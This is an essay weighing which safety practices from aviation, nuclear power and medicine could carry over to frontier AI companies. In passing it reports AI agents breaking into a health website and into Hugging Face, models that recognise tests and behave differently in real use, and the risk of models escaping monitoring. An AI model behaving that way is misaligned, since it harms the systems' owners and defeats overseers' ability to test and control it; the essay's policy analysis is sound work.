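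Accidents can't be the whole explanation, because American nuclear regulation tightened in the early 1970s without a disaster on this scale. The same accident can also lead to different responses. Physics Today's *The past and future of nuclear regulation* describes how, after Three Mile Island, European regulators began to require filters that remove radioactivity from gas released in an emergency, while American and Japanese regulators did not. In 2011, unfiltered gas from three reactors at Fukushima, Japan, forced about 100,000 people to leave their homes for years.

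Hospitals show why accidents have to be visible. They harm far more people than airlines do, but one at a time, and each case can look like bad luck.

The effect of an accident also fades. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces nuclear safety culture to the protest movements of the 1970s and argues that Congress turned against strict enforcement in the 1990s. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that the NRC was then planning to inspect plants less often, and that its chair cited the industry's strong safety culture as a reason.

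### Hostages of each other

*Hostages of Each Other*, by the political scientist Joseph Rees, is the best-known explanation of how American reactor operators changed after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Rees conducted more than a hundred interviews for the book. He describes safety practices before the accident as appalling, and credits much of the improvement to INPO, the inspection body that operators set up within nine months.

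Rees argues that operators learned from the accident that their business depended on the worst plant in the country. The public didn't distinguish between good and bad nuclear companies, so a second meltdown anywhere could have closed them all. Each operator therefore had a reason to care how other plants trained their staff, and to put up with outsiders' questions about its own training. Rees calls the result communitarian regulation, in which members of an industry hold each other to shared standards. Government regulation remained important, because the NRC could act against operators who ignored their peers.

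Akhil Bhardwaj applied the idea to AI in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026). He argues that the largest AI companies increasingly understand that they are hostages of one another, and that one company's recklessness can push the others to follow. He cites the agent that broke into an Australian government health website, and warns that a later incident could shut down a power grid or a water system. He considers government regulation essential, but asks whether the companies can act together before they lose their credibility.

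Bhardwaj's version contains two kinds of dependence with opposite effects on safety. A company has a reason to make its rivals safer if a disaster at one of them would ruin it too, but it has a reason to hurry if it would lose customers to a faster rival. Reactor operators felt mainly the first pressure because most of them were regional monopolies in 1979, so they could share their methods without losing business. AI companies sell to the same customers, who might respond to a disaster by switching to a rival instead of giving up AI.

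A shared reputation evidently doesn't persuade every company to join a body like INPO before it has suffered a disaster. Newer nuclear companies are a good test of this, because they know the history and still depend on the industry's reputation. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a government programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. A former NRC official told him that newcomers tended to see INPO as red tape. Many of them have yet to build anything, so they may join later. In July TerraPower, a developer outside that programme, became the first advanced-reactor company to join INPO itself, according to Nuclear News' *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO* (2026).

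A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. The owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, and damaging details about both companies began to emerge in court. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) recounts that the companies suddenly settled under pressure from other reactor owners, who wanted to avoid more bad publicity.

Competition law also makes it harder for AI companies to act together, because it restricts agreements between rivals. Doctorow (2026), in *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, suspects that the largest companies would welcome an exemption from this law because it would let them stop competing. A joint inspection team needn't raise this problem, but an agreement to slow down probably would.

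*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper about controlling AI models while they are running, rates industry self-regulation the weakest of four arrangements. However, its definition of self-regulation excludes schemes with independent auditors or accredited laboratories, so the rating doesn't apply to an organisation like INPO.

### Liability and insurance

A company that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it. If it buys insurance, the insurer has a reason to check its precautions. Insurance can also make the company careless, because the insurer will pay for the harm, so the effect on safety depends on how closely the insurer monitors the company.

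American courts can find a company negligent even if it followed normal practice. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case in which a tugboat lacked a working radio. Few tugs carried one, but the court held that the owner should have provided it because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards could become evidence of reasonable care in the same way. Matt Stoller goes further, arguing in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (nuclear-news, 2026) that ordinary negligence and fraud laws could make AI manageable if courts applied them to the powerful people building it.

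Medicine gives reason to doubt that lawsuits would hold AI companies to account for the harm they cause. American doctors fear lawsuits and carry expensive insurance, but few injured patients sue. In 1991 Russell Localio and colleagues estimated that only about 1.5% of patients harmed by negligence in New York hospitals filed a claim. Someone harmed by an AI model may find it even harder to prove what caused the harm.

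Liability also doesn't easily explain nuclear power's safety. Since 1957, the Price-Anderson Act has capped what the industry must pay after an accident. Operators had liability insurance in 1979, but their insurer didn't prevent the accident at Three Mile Island that year. A 1975 amendment had also made all operators share the cost of a very large accident at any plant. Trout points out that they would have paid only after such an accident, and that they formed their own insurer only after Three Mile Island.

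Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, expected to find that AI companies take risks because they couldn't pay for a disaster. He concluded that this was a minor problem for the largest ones. A single company can buy at most about $20 billion of insurance, and companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft could pay that themselves. Anthropic looked much less able to pay when he wrote, but $20 billion is now little more than 1% of its market value. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave very differently if the law made their companies hold that much cash for an accident.

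Existing insurance covers many small AI failures, such as a chatbot giving a customer false information, but generally excludes the largest, including failures of critical infrastructure. Trout therefore wants the law to require catastrophe insurance, ideally from an insurer that the AI companies jointly own. His employer could benefit from more demand for AI insurance. His evidence supports a narrower conclusion than that AI companies should pay, because it concerns a particular kind of payment. Reactor operators began to watch each other closely when the premiums they paid in advance depended on how well they ran their plants.

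### How well people can measure failure

Regulators can more easily limit something they can measure. Comparing drugs with surgery is a good test of this, because the same hospitals use both for the same patients.

An American drug company must prove to the FDA that its product is safe and effective, but a surgeon can usually try a new operation without asking a regulator. This is partly because every tablet in a packet is the same, so a trial of some tablets is evidence about the rest. An operation varies with the surgeon's skill and the patient's anatomy, and it is difficult to perform a convincing sham operation for comparison.

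Ineffective operations can stay in use for years. In the 1950s surgeons treated chest pain by tying off arteries in the chest wall, and many patients felt better. In 1959 Leonard Cobb and colleagues gave some patients the real operation and others only the skin cuts. Both groups improved about equally, and surgeons soon abandoned the operation.

Ease of measurement explains only part of the difference. Deaths after heart surgery are easy to count, and New York has published them by hospital since the early 1990s, but surgeons there don't need a regulator's approval to use a new technique. Doctors have long resisted government control of how they practise, and Congress has largely left regulation of medical practice to the states. Disasters also played a part. After a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937, a new law required drug companies to show that their products were safe.

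Regulators licensed commercial nuclear reactors for well over a decade before the first full risk assessment in 1975. Without good measurements of the risk, they assumed that bad accidents could happen and required wide safety margins. Poor measurement can therefore explain why AI companies have no numerical limits on risk, but not why they need no outside approval, since uncertainty was one of the reasons for requiring approval of reactors.

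### Strict rules for software

Software has controlled airliners under strict rules since the 1980s, though some people believe that software changes too often and is too complicated for aviation-style rules. The current standard, DO-178C, grades each program by the harm its failure could do. The number of objectives a program has to meet ranges from none, if it only plays films for passengers, to 71, if it could cause a crash.

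Developers of aircraft software must link each requirement to the code that carries it out and to the tests that check it. Suppose a program should raise the wheels only if the aircraft is off the ground and the pilot has moved the lever. For the most critical software, testers must show that each condition can change the result on its own. Kierans and colleagues argue that such documentation has helped innovation, because companies know what the regulator expects.

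IEC 62304, the main standard for medical software, is similar. It has three classes, based on whether a failure could cause no injury, a minor injury, or death or serious injury. Between 1985 and 1987, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave huge overdoses to six patients, several of whom died. Its makers had relied on software for protection that earlier machines got from physical locks.

Strict rules can therefore be applied to software, but one important part of them is hard to apply to learned behaviour. Training adjusts the billions of numbers that make up an AI model, and nobody can point to the ones that make it refuse to help with a weapon. A developer can test the refusal but can't trace it to a line of code.

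IEC 62304 offers a partial answer because it covers device makers' use of software whose development history they don't know. They must write down what they need the software to do, look up its known faults and consider how its failure could hurt someone. An AI company could treat its own model the same way, and apply the standard's stricter rules to the ordinary code around the model, such as the program that decides which files an agent may open.

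Following a standard doesn't guarantee that the requirements are right. On the 737 MAX, MCAS worked much as its designers had specified, but the specification was dangerous. AI companies would face this problem more often, because people use a general model for purposes that nobody specified.

### Speed and competition

When a company expects a rival's release within weeks, each week of testing clearly increases the risk that the rival will release first. Trout distinguishes between failures that customers notice and rare catastrophes. Competition encourages companies to fix the failures customers notice, because customers prefer a chatbot that invents fewer facts. It gives companies little reason to spend money preventing a disaster that may never happen, particularly if most of the victims would be other people. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety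 research to have higher priority.

The history of American airlines suggests that competition need not make an industry less safe. The government controlled fares and routes until 1978, when Congress opened the industry to competition. Hundreds of new airlines applied to the FAA for certificates, but fatal accident rates continued to fall. Airlines could cut fares and meals, but the law still set minimum standards for maintenance and crew training.

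Financial pressure may still have affected airline safety. Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially if they were small. An AI start-up that is losing billions may be in a similar position, but it has no equivalent of the FAA's minimum safety standards.

AI also changes quickly, so a safety assessment can be out of date before it is finished. AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) argues that nuclear power is a poor model for AI in this respect and recommends finance, where a trading firm can lose millions in seconds. Banks give each type of risk an owner, and the owners meet regularly to discuss new threats. Speed is a good reason to prefer such methods to a two-year review, but it does little to justify having no outside check, since bank regulators supervise firms whose risks change by the hour.

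### Licensed professionals

A pilot who takes off in an unsafe aircraft can lose her licence and her career, which gives her a reason to refuse an order to fly one. Shared training teaches members of a profession what a competent colleague would do. AI engineers need no licence, so they have neither this reason to refuse nor this shared training.

The operators at Three Mile Island had licences, and so does nearly every surgeon. Most American aircraft engineers don't, because state laws generally exempt engineers who work for manufacturers. The FAA approves the aircraft, and safety depends much more on that approval than on each designer's qualifications.

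American licensing boards introduced a professional examination for software engineers in 2013. They dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. Without a law that required the qualification for certain jobs, few engineers had any reason to get it. Licensing seems most useful for people who must make urgent decisions alone, such as pilots. At an AI company, the closest equivalent might be the on-call engineer who can shut down a model.

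### Harm that users cause

Some of the worst harm from AI could come from users who intend it, whereas most aircraft accidents are unintentional. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) explains why intent changes how risk is calculated. Engineers can often estimate the rate of accidental failures from past data. But an attacker looks for the weakest point, so a fault that would occur by accident once in a million times can occur every time the attacker tries.

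The older industries have faced attackers too. After a series of hijackings in 1961, Congress made hijacking a federal crime, and the government began to put armed guards on some flights. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government created a new agency to take over aviation security. The law can also make a company responsible for precautions against other people's crimes. Reactor operators have to guard their plants, and Kierans and colleagues note that they remain liable for harm by outsiders if their security was inadequate.

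Airlines have had a lot of help with security. They don't investigate terrorist groups themselves, for example, and an AI company would struggle to find out whether a user asking about viruses belongs to a terrorist group.

AI can also harm many people so slightly that nobody recognises it as an accident. If a chatbot makes a million people slightly worse at handling disagreements, there is no single event to investigate, as there is after a plane crash. AI Frontiers recommends borrowing from environmental regulation, which deals with damage to people who never bought the product. Pollution rules show that governments can act on this kind of harm, but governments usually need years of statistics first.

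### Owners and investors

Executives usually keep their posts for a few years, but a serious accident may be decades away. Trout argues that this makes it hard to hold them accountable for preventing rare disasters, especially when investors judge the company on its latest results.

Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 illustrates how little disclosure alone may do to reduce risk. Its prospectus devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors and warned that AI could pose catastrophic risks to humanity, according to Alberto Toscano's *The Superintelligence Racket* (nuclear-news, 2026). American law requires a company to tell investors about its important risks, but not to reduce them. Investors bought the shares in the largest flotation in history.

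Most large airlines and drug makers have shareholders, so having them can't be what distinguishes AI companies. Nuclear power allows a direct comparison, because from the late 1990s about half of America's reactors moved from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power in competitive markets. A 2014 study by Catherine Hausman found no sign that safety got worse after the change. By some measures it improved, perhaps because the new owners lost more money when a plant shut down.

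The owners of nuclear plants needed their reactors to run steadily. Much of an AI company's value depends on models it hasn't built yet, so its investors have more reason to care about the next release. Expectations of rapid growth probably explain more of the difference than ownership by shareholders does. Most American hospitals have no shareholders, because they are non-profit or public, and they still harm many patients.

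### What the incidents of 2026 changed

If AI companies respond to accidents as other industries did, the Hugging Face break-in and the incidents around it should have led to changes beyond the company responsible. OpenAI tightened its monitoring and gave staff clearer instructions for stopping a test. Other companies signed the White House accord, and both Anthropic and OpenAI brought in outside evaluators.

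The public pressure came partly from inside the industry. In late July, a week after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the break-in, employees of frontier companies organised an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It drew more than 1,300 signatures, according to *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (Scott, 2026). Four days before the letter, 25 companies and organisations, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, had called for wider use of models that anyone can download and modify. Reactor operators after 1979 could agree more easily on what safe operation meant, because they all ran similar machines and none of them distributed copies for others to use.

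*Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks* (Steinbock, 2026) argues that the accord means little because nobody can effectively enforce it. That is fair, but INPO was also voluntary, and the reactor operators needed nine months to set it up. On the same timetable, AI companies would have until April 2027 to create a comparable body.

The incidents also harmed the AI industry much less. Three Mile Island's owner lost a reactor that had been in commercial service for only three months, and the clean-up cost about $1 billion. OpenAI paused some training and repaired its systems. Anthropic's successful flotation four months after the break-in suggests that investors didn't see the break-in as a threat to the whole industry. CNAS (2025), a Washington research organisation, warned that one large AI disaster could destroy public trust as nuclear accidents did. So far, the effect of the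 2026 incidents looks more like that of the Grand Canyon collision, which led to hearings and promises two years before Congress passed a strong law.

### What time may change

Several of the causes exist because the industry is young. Legislators have only begun to write duties for AI companies, and insurers have few past losses on which to base prices. Investors may also accept steadier growth once the market matures. But similar changes took decades in other industries. The United States passed its first federal aviation safety law 32 years before it created the agency that became today's FAA, and private companies had been allowed to develop reactors for 25 years before they founded INPO. AI companies published their first safety frameworks in 2023.

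Competition could ease if only a few companies can afford to train the best models. It could also intensify, because AI does a growing share of the research that produces new models. Companies would then have less time for each safety decision just as those decisions became more important.

Better tests will help with measurement, but they won't give a model a parts list like an aircraft's, and a general-purpose model will never have a complete list of uses. AI companies will also still have to deal with people who want to misuse their models, as airlines deal with hijackers. A hijacker has to board a particular aircraft, whereas a trick that works on one copy of a model will usually work on every other copy. Someone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards, and the company can't take the copy back.

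## The case for and against copying the older industries

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson on why he left OpenAI's safety team. He argues that frontier AI companies should work like the aviation and nuclear industries.

Robinson had spent three and a half years at OpenAI. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches and led the drafting of its Preparedness Framework, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*, an AFP story. He isn't a programmer. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes his job as explaining the engineers' work to outsiders, and reports that he joined in 2023 sceptical of both the grand promises about AI and the predictions of doom. He now thinks the warnings of catastrophe could be right. His background qualifies him better to describe how OpenAI prepares a launch than to predict what future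 models will be able to do.

OpenAI releases products, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. Robinson wrote that this "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wants layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as Constantin reports. OpenAI replied with a list of improvements, including better live monitoring of its models, but Robinson's complaint was that it makes its improvements after something has gone wrong.

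Accounts differ on what remedy the former OpenAI safety leader wants. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blames the culture rather than a missing rule. Talking Points Memo, drawing on a later interview, reports that he thinks government regulation is necessary. He could hold both views, since rules can be necessary without being enough, as at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, where staff had plenty of rules and still washed away the evidence of a leak.

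The argument for copying the older industries depends on four claims:

1. AI could do harm on a scale comparable to accidents in those industries.
2. Their safety practices are what made them safer.
3. The same practices would work in AI companies.
4. The benefit would be worth the cost.

### Whether AI could do comparable harm

The comparison with aviation can apply even if AI doesn't threaten humanity. Congress began regulating American flying when a typical crash killed only a few people, and the deadliest accident involving a single aircraft, in Japan in 1985, killed 520. Chernobyl, the worst nuclear accident, killed about 30 people within months, although a United Nations-backed study in 2005 projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed. American regulators had been licensing reactors for decades before the accident, because of the harm a reactor could do rather than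 harm already done. OpenAI's framework already covers harms that would kill or gravely injure thousands.

Sceptics can reply that no AI accident has yet killed people on this scale, and that most uses of AI, such as rewriting a job application, carry no such danger. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) collects related objections. AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas a nuclear weapon has one purpose, and people disagree about the risks of AI far more than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. These objections are a good argument against applying reactor-style rules to everyone who uses AI, but a weaker one against strict rules for the few companies that train the most capable models.

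In his Talking Points Memo article, Josh Marshall finds aviation-style rules reasonable whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or the companies are just reckless. How much such rules could achieve still depends on which is true, because better organisation can correct recklessness, but even a careful company might have a disaster if the technology is inherently dangerous.

### Whether the practices made the older industries safer

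After the TWA crash near Dulles in 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and crashes of this kind became much rarer. Investigators had identified the problem, engineers had a remedy, and the regulator made every airline install it. In this case, neither technology nor regulation would have done as much alone.

The evidence for individual practices is much weaker. Researchers have studied the surgical checklist more closely than most practices, and it gave impressive results in some places but almost none in Ontario. Airlines improved their aircraft, navigation, training and rules during the same decades, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed to safety. Hatz cites similar warnings from historians of nuclear policy, who have only one history to study.

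Aviation's safety practices, taken together, very probably made flying safer, but it is hard to tell which of them contributed most. A company that copies only the practices outsiders can see, such as a committee and a form, may leave out the ones that improved safety.

### Whether any organisation can prevent disaster

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied Three Mile Island for the presidential commission on the accident, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that good organisation can't make some systems safe. His theory depends on two properties. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect each other in ways that operators don't foresee and may not be able to see. In a tightly coupled system, each event quickly causes the next, leaving little time to step in.

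A university is complex but loosely coupled, because a room-booking mistake can usually wait a few days to be fixed. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A reactor is both complex and tightly coupled, so Perrow expected small faults to combine into a serious accident sooner or later, however good the staff were. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the nature of the system, not because they are common.

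Perrow thought that complexity and tight coupling make conflicting demands on an organisation. In a complex system, people on the spot have to improvise when they face a situation nobody wrote a procedure for, but tight coupling leaves no time for discussion, so they also have to follow rehearsed orders at once. Extra safeguards may not help, since each one adds new interactions. He recommended abandoning nuclear power, but accepting air travel and continuing to improve it.

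In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts of the University of California, Berkeley, began studying what are now called high-reliability organisations, which run dangerous systems with very few accidents. The original cases were a nuclear power plant, air traffic control and aircraft carriers, according to *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, a blogger's rough notes on the field. On the carriers, the Berkeley team saw officers give orders by rank in quiet periods, but when the deck was busy, decisions moved to whoever knew most about the problem. Perrow had thought this combination impossible. Even a junior sailor who saw something wrong could stop a landing.

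Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later summarised the research as five habits:

- treating small failures as signs of larger ones
- distrusting simple explanations
- watching what is actually happening, not just the plan
- keeping spare capacity to recover from surprises
- letting expertise outrank seniority in a crisis

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows what can happen without the second habit. NASA sorted faults into familiar and unfamiliar ones, and people played down the damage as a maintenance problem with the shuttle's tiles. Columbia broke apart on its return in 2003, killing all seven astronauts.

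Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many more close calls than the high-reliability theory had led him to expect. One night during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. The alarm system was linked to other bases, and at an airfield in Wisconsin a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, the signal for fighters carrying nuclear weapons to take off. A safeguard had created the danger, as Perrow's theory predicts. But an officer stopped the fighters by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights, and no accident with an American weapon has ever caused a nuclear explosion.

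The Berkeley team chose organisations with good records, so its research can't show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Nancy Leveson and colleagues objected in 2009 that air traffic control is less tightly coupled than it looks, because controllers keep aircraft miles apart and usually have time to correct a mistake. The system's designers had reduced the danger before the controllers' good habits had any effect.

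AI companies could also loosen the coupling of their systems, because they choose how tightly to couple them. A laboratory in which researchers read each result before trying the next thing is loosely coupled, like a university. One that leaves hundreds of agents running overnight with a route to the internet is tightly coupled, as OpenAI found in July. A company could loosen the coupling by giving agents fewer connections, making them wait between risky steps and stopping them automatically when nobody can explain an alarm. These measures would all slow the work down, which may be the main drawback of applying Perrow's argument.

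Aviation shows that an industry can make accidents in a complex system extremely rare, but it has not eliminated them. Society has learned from plane crashes, and it could learn from AI accidents in the same way if the worst of them were like a plane crash. But if a single AI accident could be irreversible, making accidents rare would not be enough, and Perrow's advice to leave some systems unbuilt would deserve more weight than any advice about how to run them.

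### Whether checklists suit research

*High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies* gives reasons to doubt that research on such organisations applies well to AI laboratories. Reactor crews and air traffic controllers do roughly the same job every day, and their mistakes usually show up quickly. AI researchers try something new each week and may not learn for months that a model has developed an unwanted behaviour. A checklist for work that nobody understands could easily become a formality, as the surgical checklist did at the Ontario hospital where nurses ticked every box before the operation began.

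The notes also describe a hospital programme based on high-reliability principles, after which serious safety events fell to zero over nine years. The blogger doubted this with good reason, because the hospital counted only "deviations from the standard of care" that its own staff reported and reviewed, and the reporting systems at many American hospitals miss most harm. Hospital work is also more like running a reactor than doing research, since surgeons repeat the same operations.

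Flight testing is a better comparison. Nobody knows exactly how a new aircraft will behave near its top speed, so the team approaches that speed in small steps. Engineers check the vibration data after each step before clearing the pilot to go faster. The crew agrees beforehand which readings will end the test, and anyone who sees one can call a halt. These procedures limit the risk even though the team can't predict what it will find.

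An AI laboratory could divide its work in the same way. A researcher can't learn from a form whether a new training method will work, but before starting a run she can confirm that the monitor is on, that the agents can't reach the internet and that the person on call knows how to stop them. OpenAI's July tests would have failed the monitor check.

### Attackers, test-wise models and copies

Robinson warned that models are getting better at detecting tests and might behave differently in real use. Car regulators have had a similar problem. In 2015 the American government revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less until it ended. Researchers had found the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI company can likewise compare a model's test results with records of its everyday work. However, nobody can reliably find a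 model's intentions by reading the numbers that make it up, the way investigators could find Volkswagen's trick in the cars' software.

Attackers also make it harder for AI companies to copy aviation's openness about safety problems, which is one of that industry's best practices. An airline can warn the world about a confusing cockpit switch, but an AI company that describes how someone got past its safeguards may help the next attacker. It may have to tell rivals and regulators privately, then publish the details after fixing the problem. Security researchers already do this with software flaws, so AI companies have reason to change how they report incidents but not to stop reporting them.

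A more serious difference is that AI models can be copied. Nuclear inspectors can detect a theft of uranium by weighing what remains, but a thief can copy an AI model without removing the original. Hatz includes the risk from releasing a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it work), which has no direct nuclear parallel, among the limits of the nuclear comparison.

The effect of copying the older industries' safety practices depends on who holds the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can correct every copy overnight, which no aircraft maker can do with a fleet, but it can't correct copies that people have downloaded. OpenAI's trial-and-error method therefore has some merit when the company can undo a mistake, but much less when it can't. A company that plans to let people download a dangerous model needs to check it before release, as a drug maker does.

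### How nuclear comparisons go wrong

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early control of the technology, rivalry between states, international agencies and domestic safety rules. Her review shows how easily the word "nuclear" can lump different things together. A writer might cite the destructive power of a bomb to argue that AI is dangerous, then recommend the inspections used at power stations. But a power reactor can't explode like a bomb, and its inspectors mostly look for leaks, broken equipment and careless work. The writer would need a separate reason to think that AI would fail in ways that such inspections can catch.

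Proposals to copy an institution can also overlook its history. Many writers propose an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations body that checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. Hatz found that most analyses of the idea also stressed its limits. The agency has struggled to enforce its own rules, and software is much harder to track than uranium. An AI version could easily have the same weaknesses and lack the physical material that makes nuclear inspections possible.

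A comparison can become outdated. Hatz notes that early writers often studied the discovery of fission and the first attempts to control nuclear technology in the 1940s, while many later ones turned to treaties and safety regulation. She suspects the most useful comparison may change faster than researchers can publish.

Hatz still thinks the comparison is useful, partly because finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI is instructive. She describes the works on domestic safety rules, the group closest to the practices compared here, as "quite optimistic" about adapting those rules. But she included only works that drew on nuclear cases and made recommendations, so her sample largely leaves out people who considered the comparison and dropped it as useless. The review is a good guide to how people argue, but it can't show that their recommendations would work.

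### Whether it would be worth the cost

Opponents of heavy regulation often cite American nuclear power. No American reactor ordered after 1973 entered service until Vogtle's in 2023, and the two new reactors there cost roughly $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Utilities burned coal and gas instead. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution worldwide, so blocking reactors may have caused far more deaths than it prevented. Rules that delayed an AI system able to find new medicines could likewise cause deaths that nobody would count.

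Regulation was only one cause of the stall in reactor construction. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and interest rates rose. Utilities cancelled coal plants as well as reactors. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that the cost of a reactor's containment building had more than doubled since 1976, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase.

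Aviation grew enormously under strict rules. One reason may be that the FAA approves a design once and the maker can then build thousands of copies, whereas American utilities often varied the designs of their reactors. Regulators could treat AI like aviation by approving a company's testing and monitoring system, then allowing routine updates under it. If every new version needed a review lasting years, the fear of stagnation would be justified.

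President Trump strongly opposes government regulation of AI and calls the idea that it is dangerous a "hoax", according to Japan Today. Vice-President JD Vance argued in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and that large companies might ask for safety rules to keep out smaller rivals. The administration also wants to stay ahead of China.

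Vance's point about large companies is a good one, because an audit costing a few million dollars would be trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. That is a reason to exempt small developers, as New York's law does. The worry about China is a strong reason to avoid an approval process that lasts years, but hardly a reason to oppose protecting engineers from being fired for reporting near misses. The administration brokered an accord that includes auditors and internal controls, so it evidently objects more to making these practices mandatory than to the practices themselves. But if compliance is voluntary, the company that follows the accord most carefully bears the highest cost.

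Safety work can also encourage people to take more risks. Hatz describes Stafford and colleagues' model of technology races, in which investing in safety sometimes increases the danger because developers release immature systems sooner. The result is theoretical, but a board could plausibly approve a launch more readily because it has just hired respected auditors.

For a given practice, some of the four claims may therefore hold while others fail. Weak evidence may be enough to justify a measure that is easy to adopt and reverse, such as changing whom the testers report to, but a law that could delay useful products for years needs much better evidence.

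### Which practices could carry over

The table sorts some of the older industries' practices by what an AI company would need in order to use them.

| Practice | What it needs | Could AI companies use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety staff who don't report to product managers | A decision by the company or a legislature | Now |
| Protected reporting of near misses | A list of events to report, and staff who trust the promise | Now |
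| Authority to stop a test or launch | Named people who have practised using it | Now |
| A numerical limit on risk | Estimates of how often models cause serious harm | After better measurement |
| Approval based on a safety case | Tests that a model can't easily recognise or outwit | After better measurement |
| Insurance priced by safety record | A history of losses, or good substitutes for one | After better measurement |
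| Duplicate safety equipment | Parts that fail independently | Only in a different form |
| Certifying each batch of a drug | A fixed recipe and units that behave alike | Only in a different form |
| Consent and gradual dosing in trials | Volunteers who bear most of the risk themselves | Only in a different form |

An AI company can decide that its testers shouldn't work for the executive who is waiting to sell the model, even if it doesn't know how often the model lies. Rules on independence, reporting and authority to stop work apply to people, who respond to bosses and deadlines in AI companies much as they do elsewhere. These practices still need preparation. Hatz cites a recommendation that developers decide in advance which incidents count as reportable, since they may be tempted to exclude an embarrassing one after it happens. Letting the expert decide also needs care, because the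 person who knows most about building a model may not worry most about how it could go wrong.

These practices are easy to write down but can be hard to establish. Weick and Sutcliffe warn that an organisation's visible features are the easiest to change and its assumptions the hardest. Giving engineers the authority to stop a launch changes very little if they believe that using it will end their careers.

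The practices that need measurement could do harm if companies adopted them too early, because staff can easily adjust their estimates to fit a limit when nobody can check whether it has been met. That doesn't justify waiting for better science before setting any limits. An AI company could insist on a wide safety margin, as the early reactor regulators did. For example, it could keep its most capable untested models off the internet without estimating how likely they are to escape.

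Some safety practices, such as installing duplicate equipment, depend on the physical plant. A trick that fools one copy of an AI model will probably fool a second copy too, so a company that wants a backup has to combine different kinds of protection, for example a second model from another developer, a locked-down network and a person who checks the results.

Drug trials rely on volunteers who can weigh the risk and refuse, but patients have no such choice when an AI agent attacks their hospital's computers. Gradual dosing applies better to AI, as Anthropic's phased release of Mythos suggests, provided that the company studies what the model has done for its first users before adding more.
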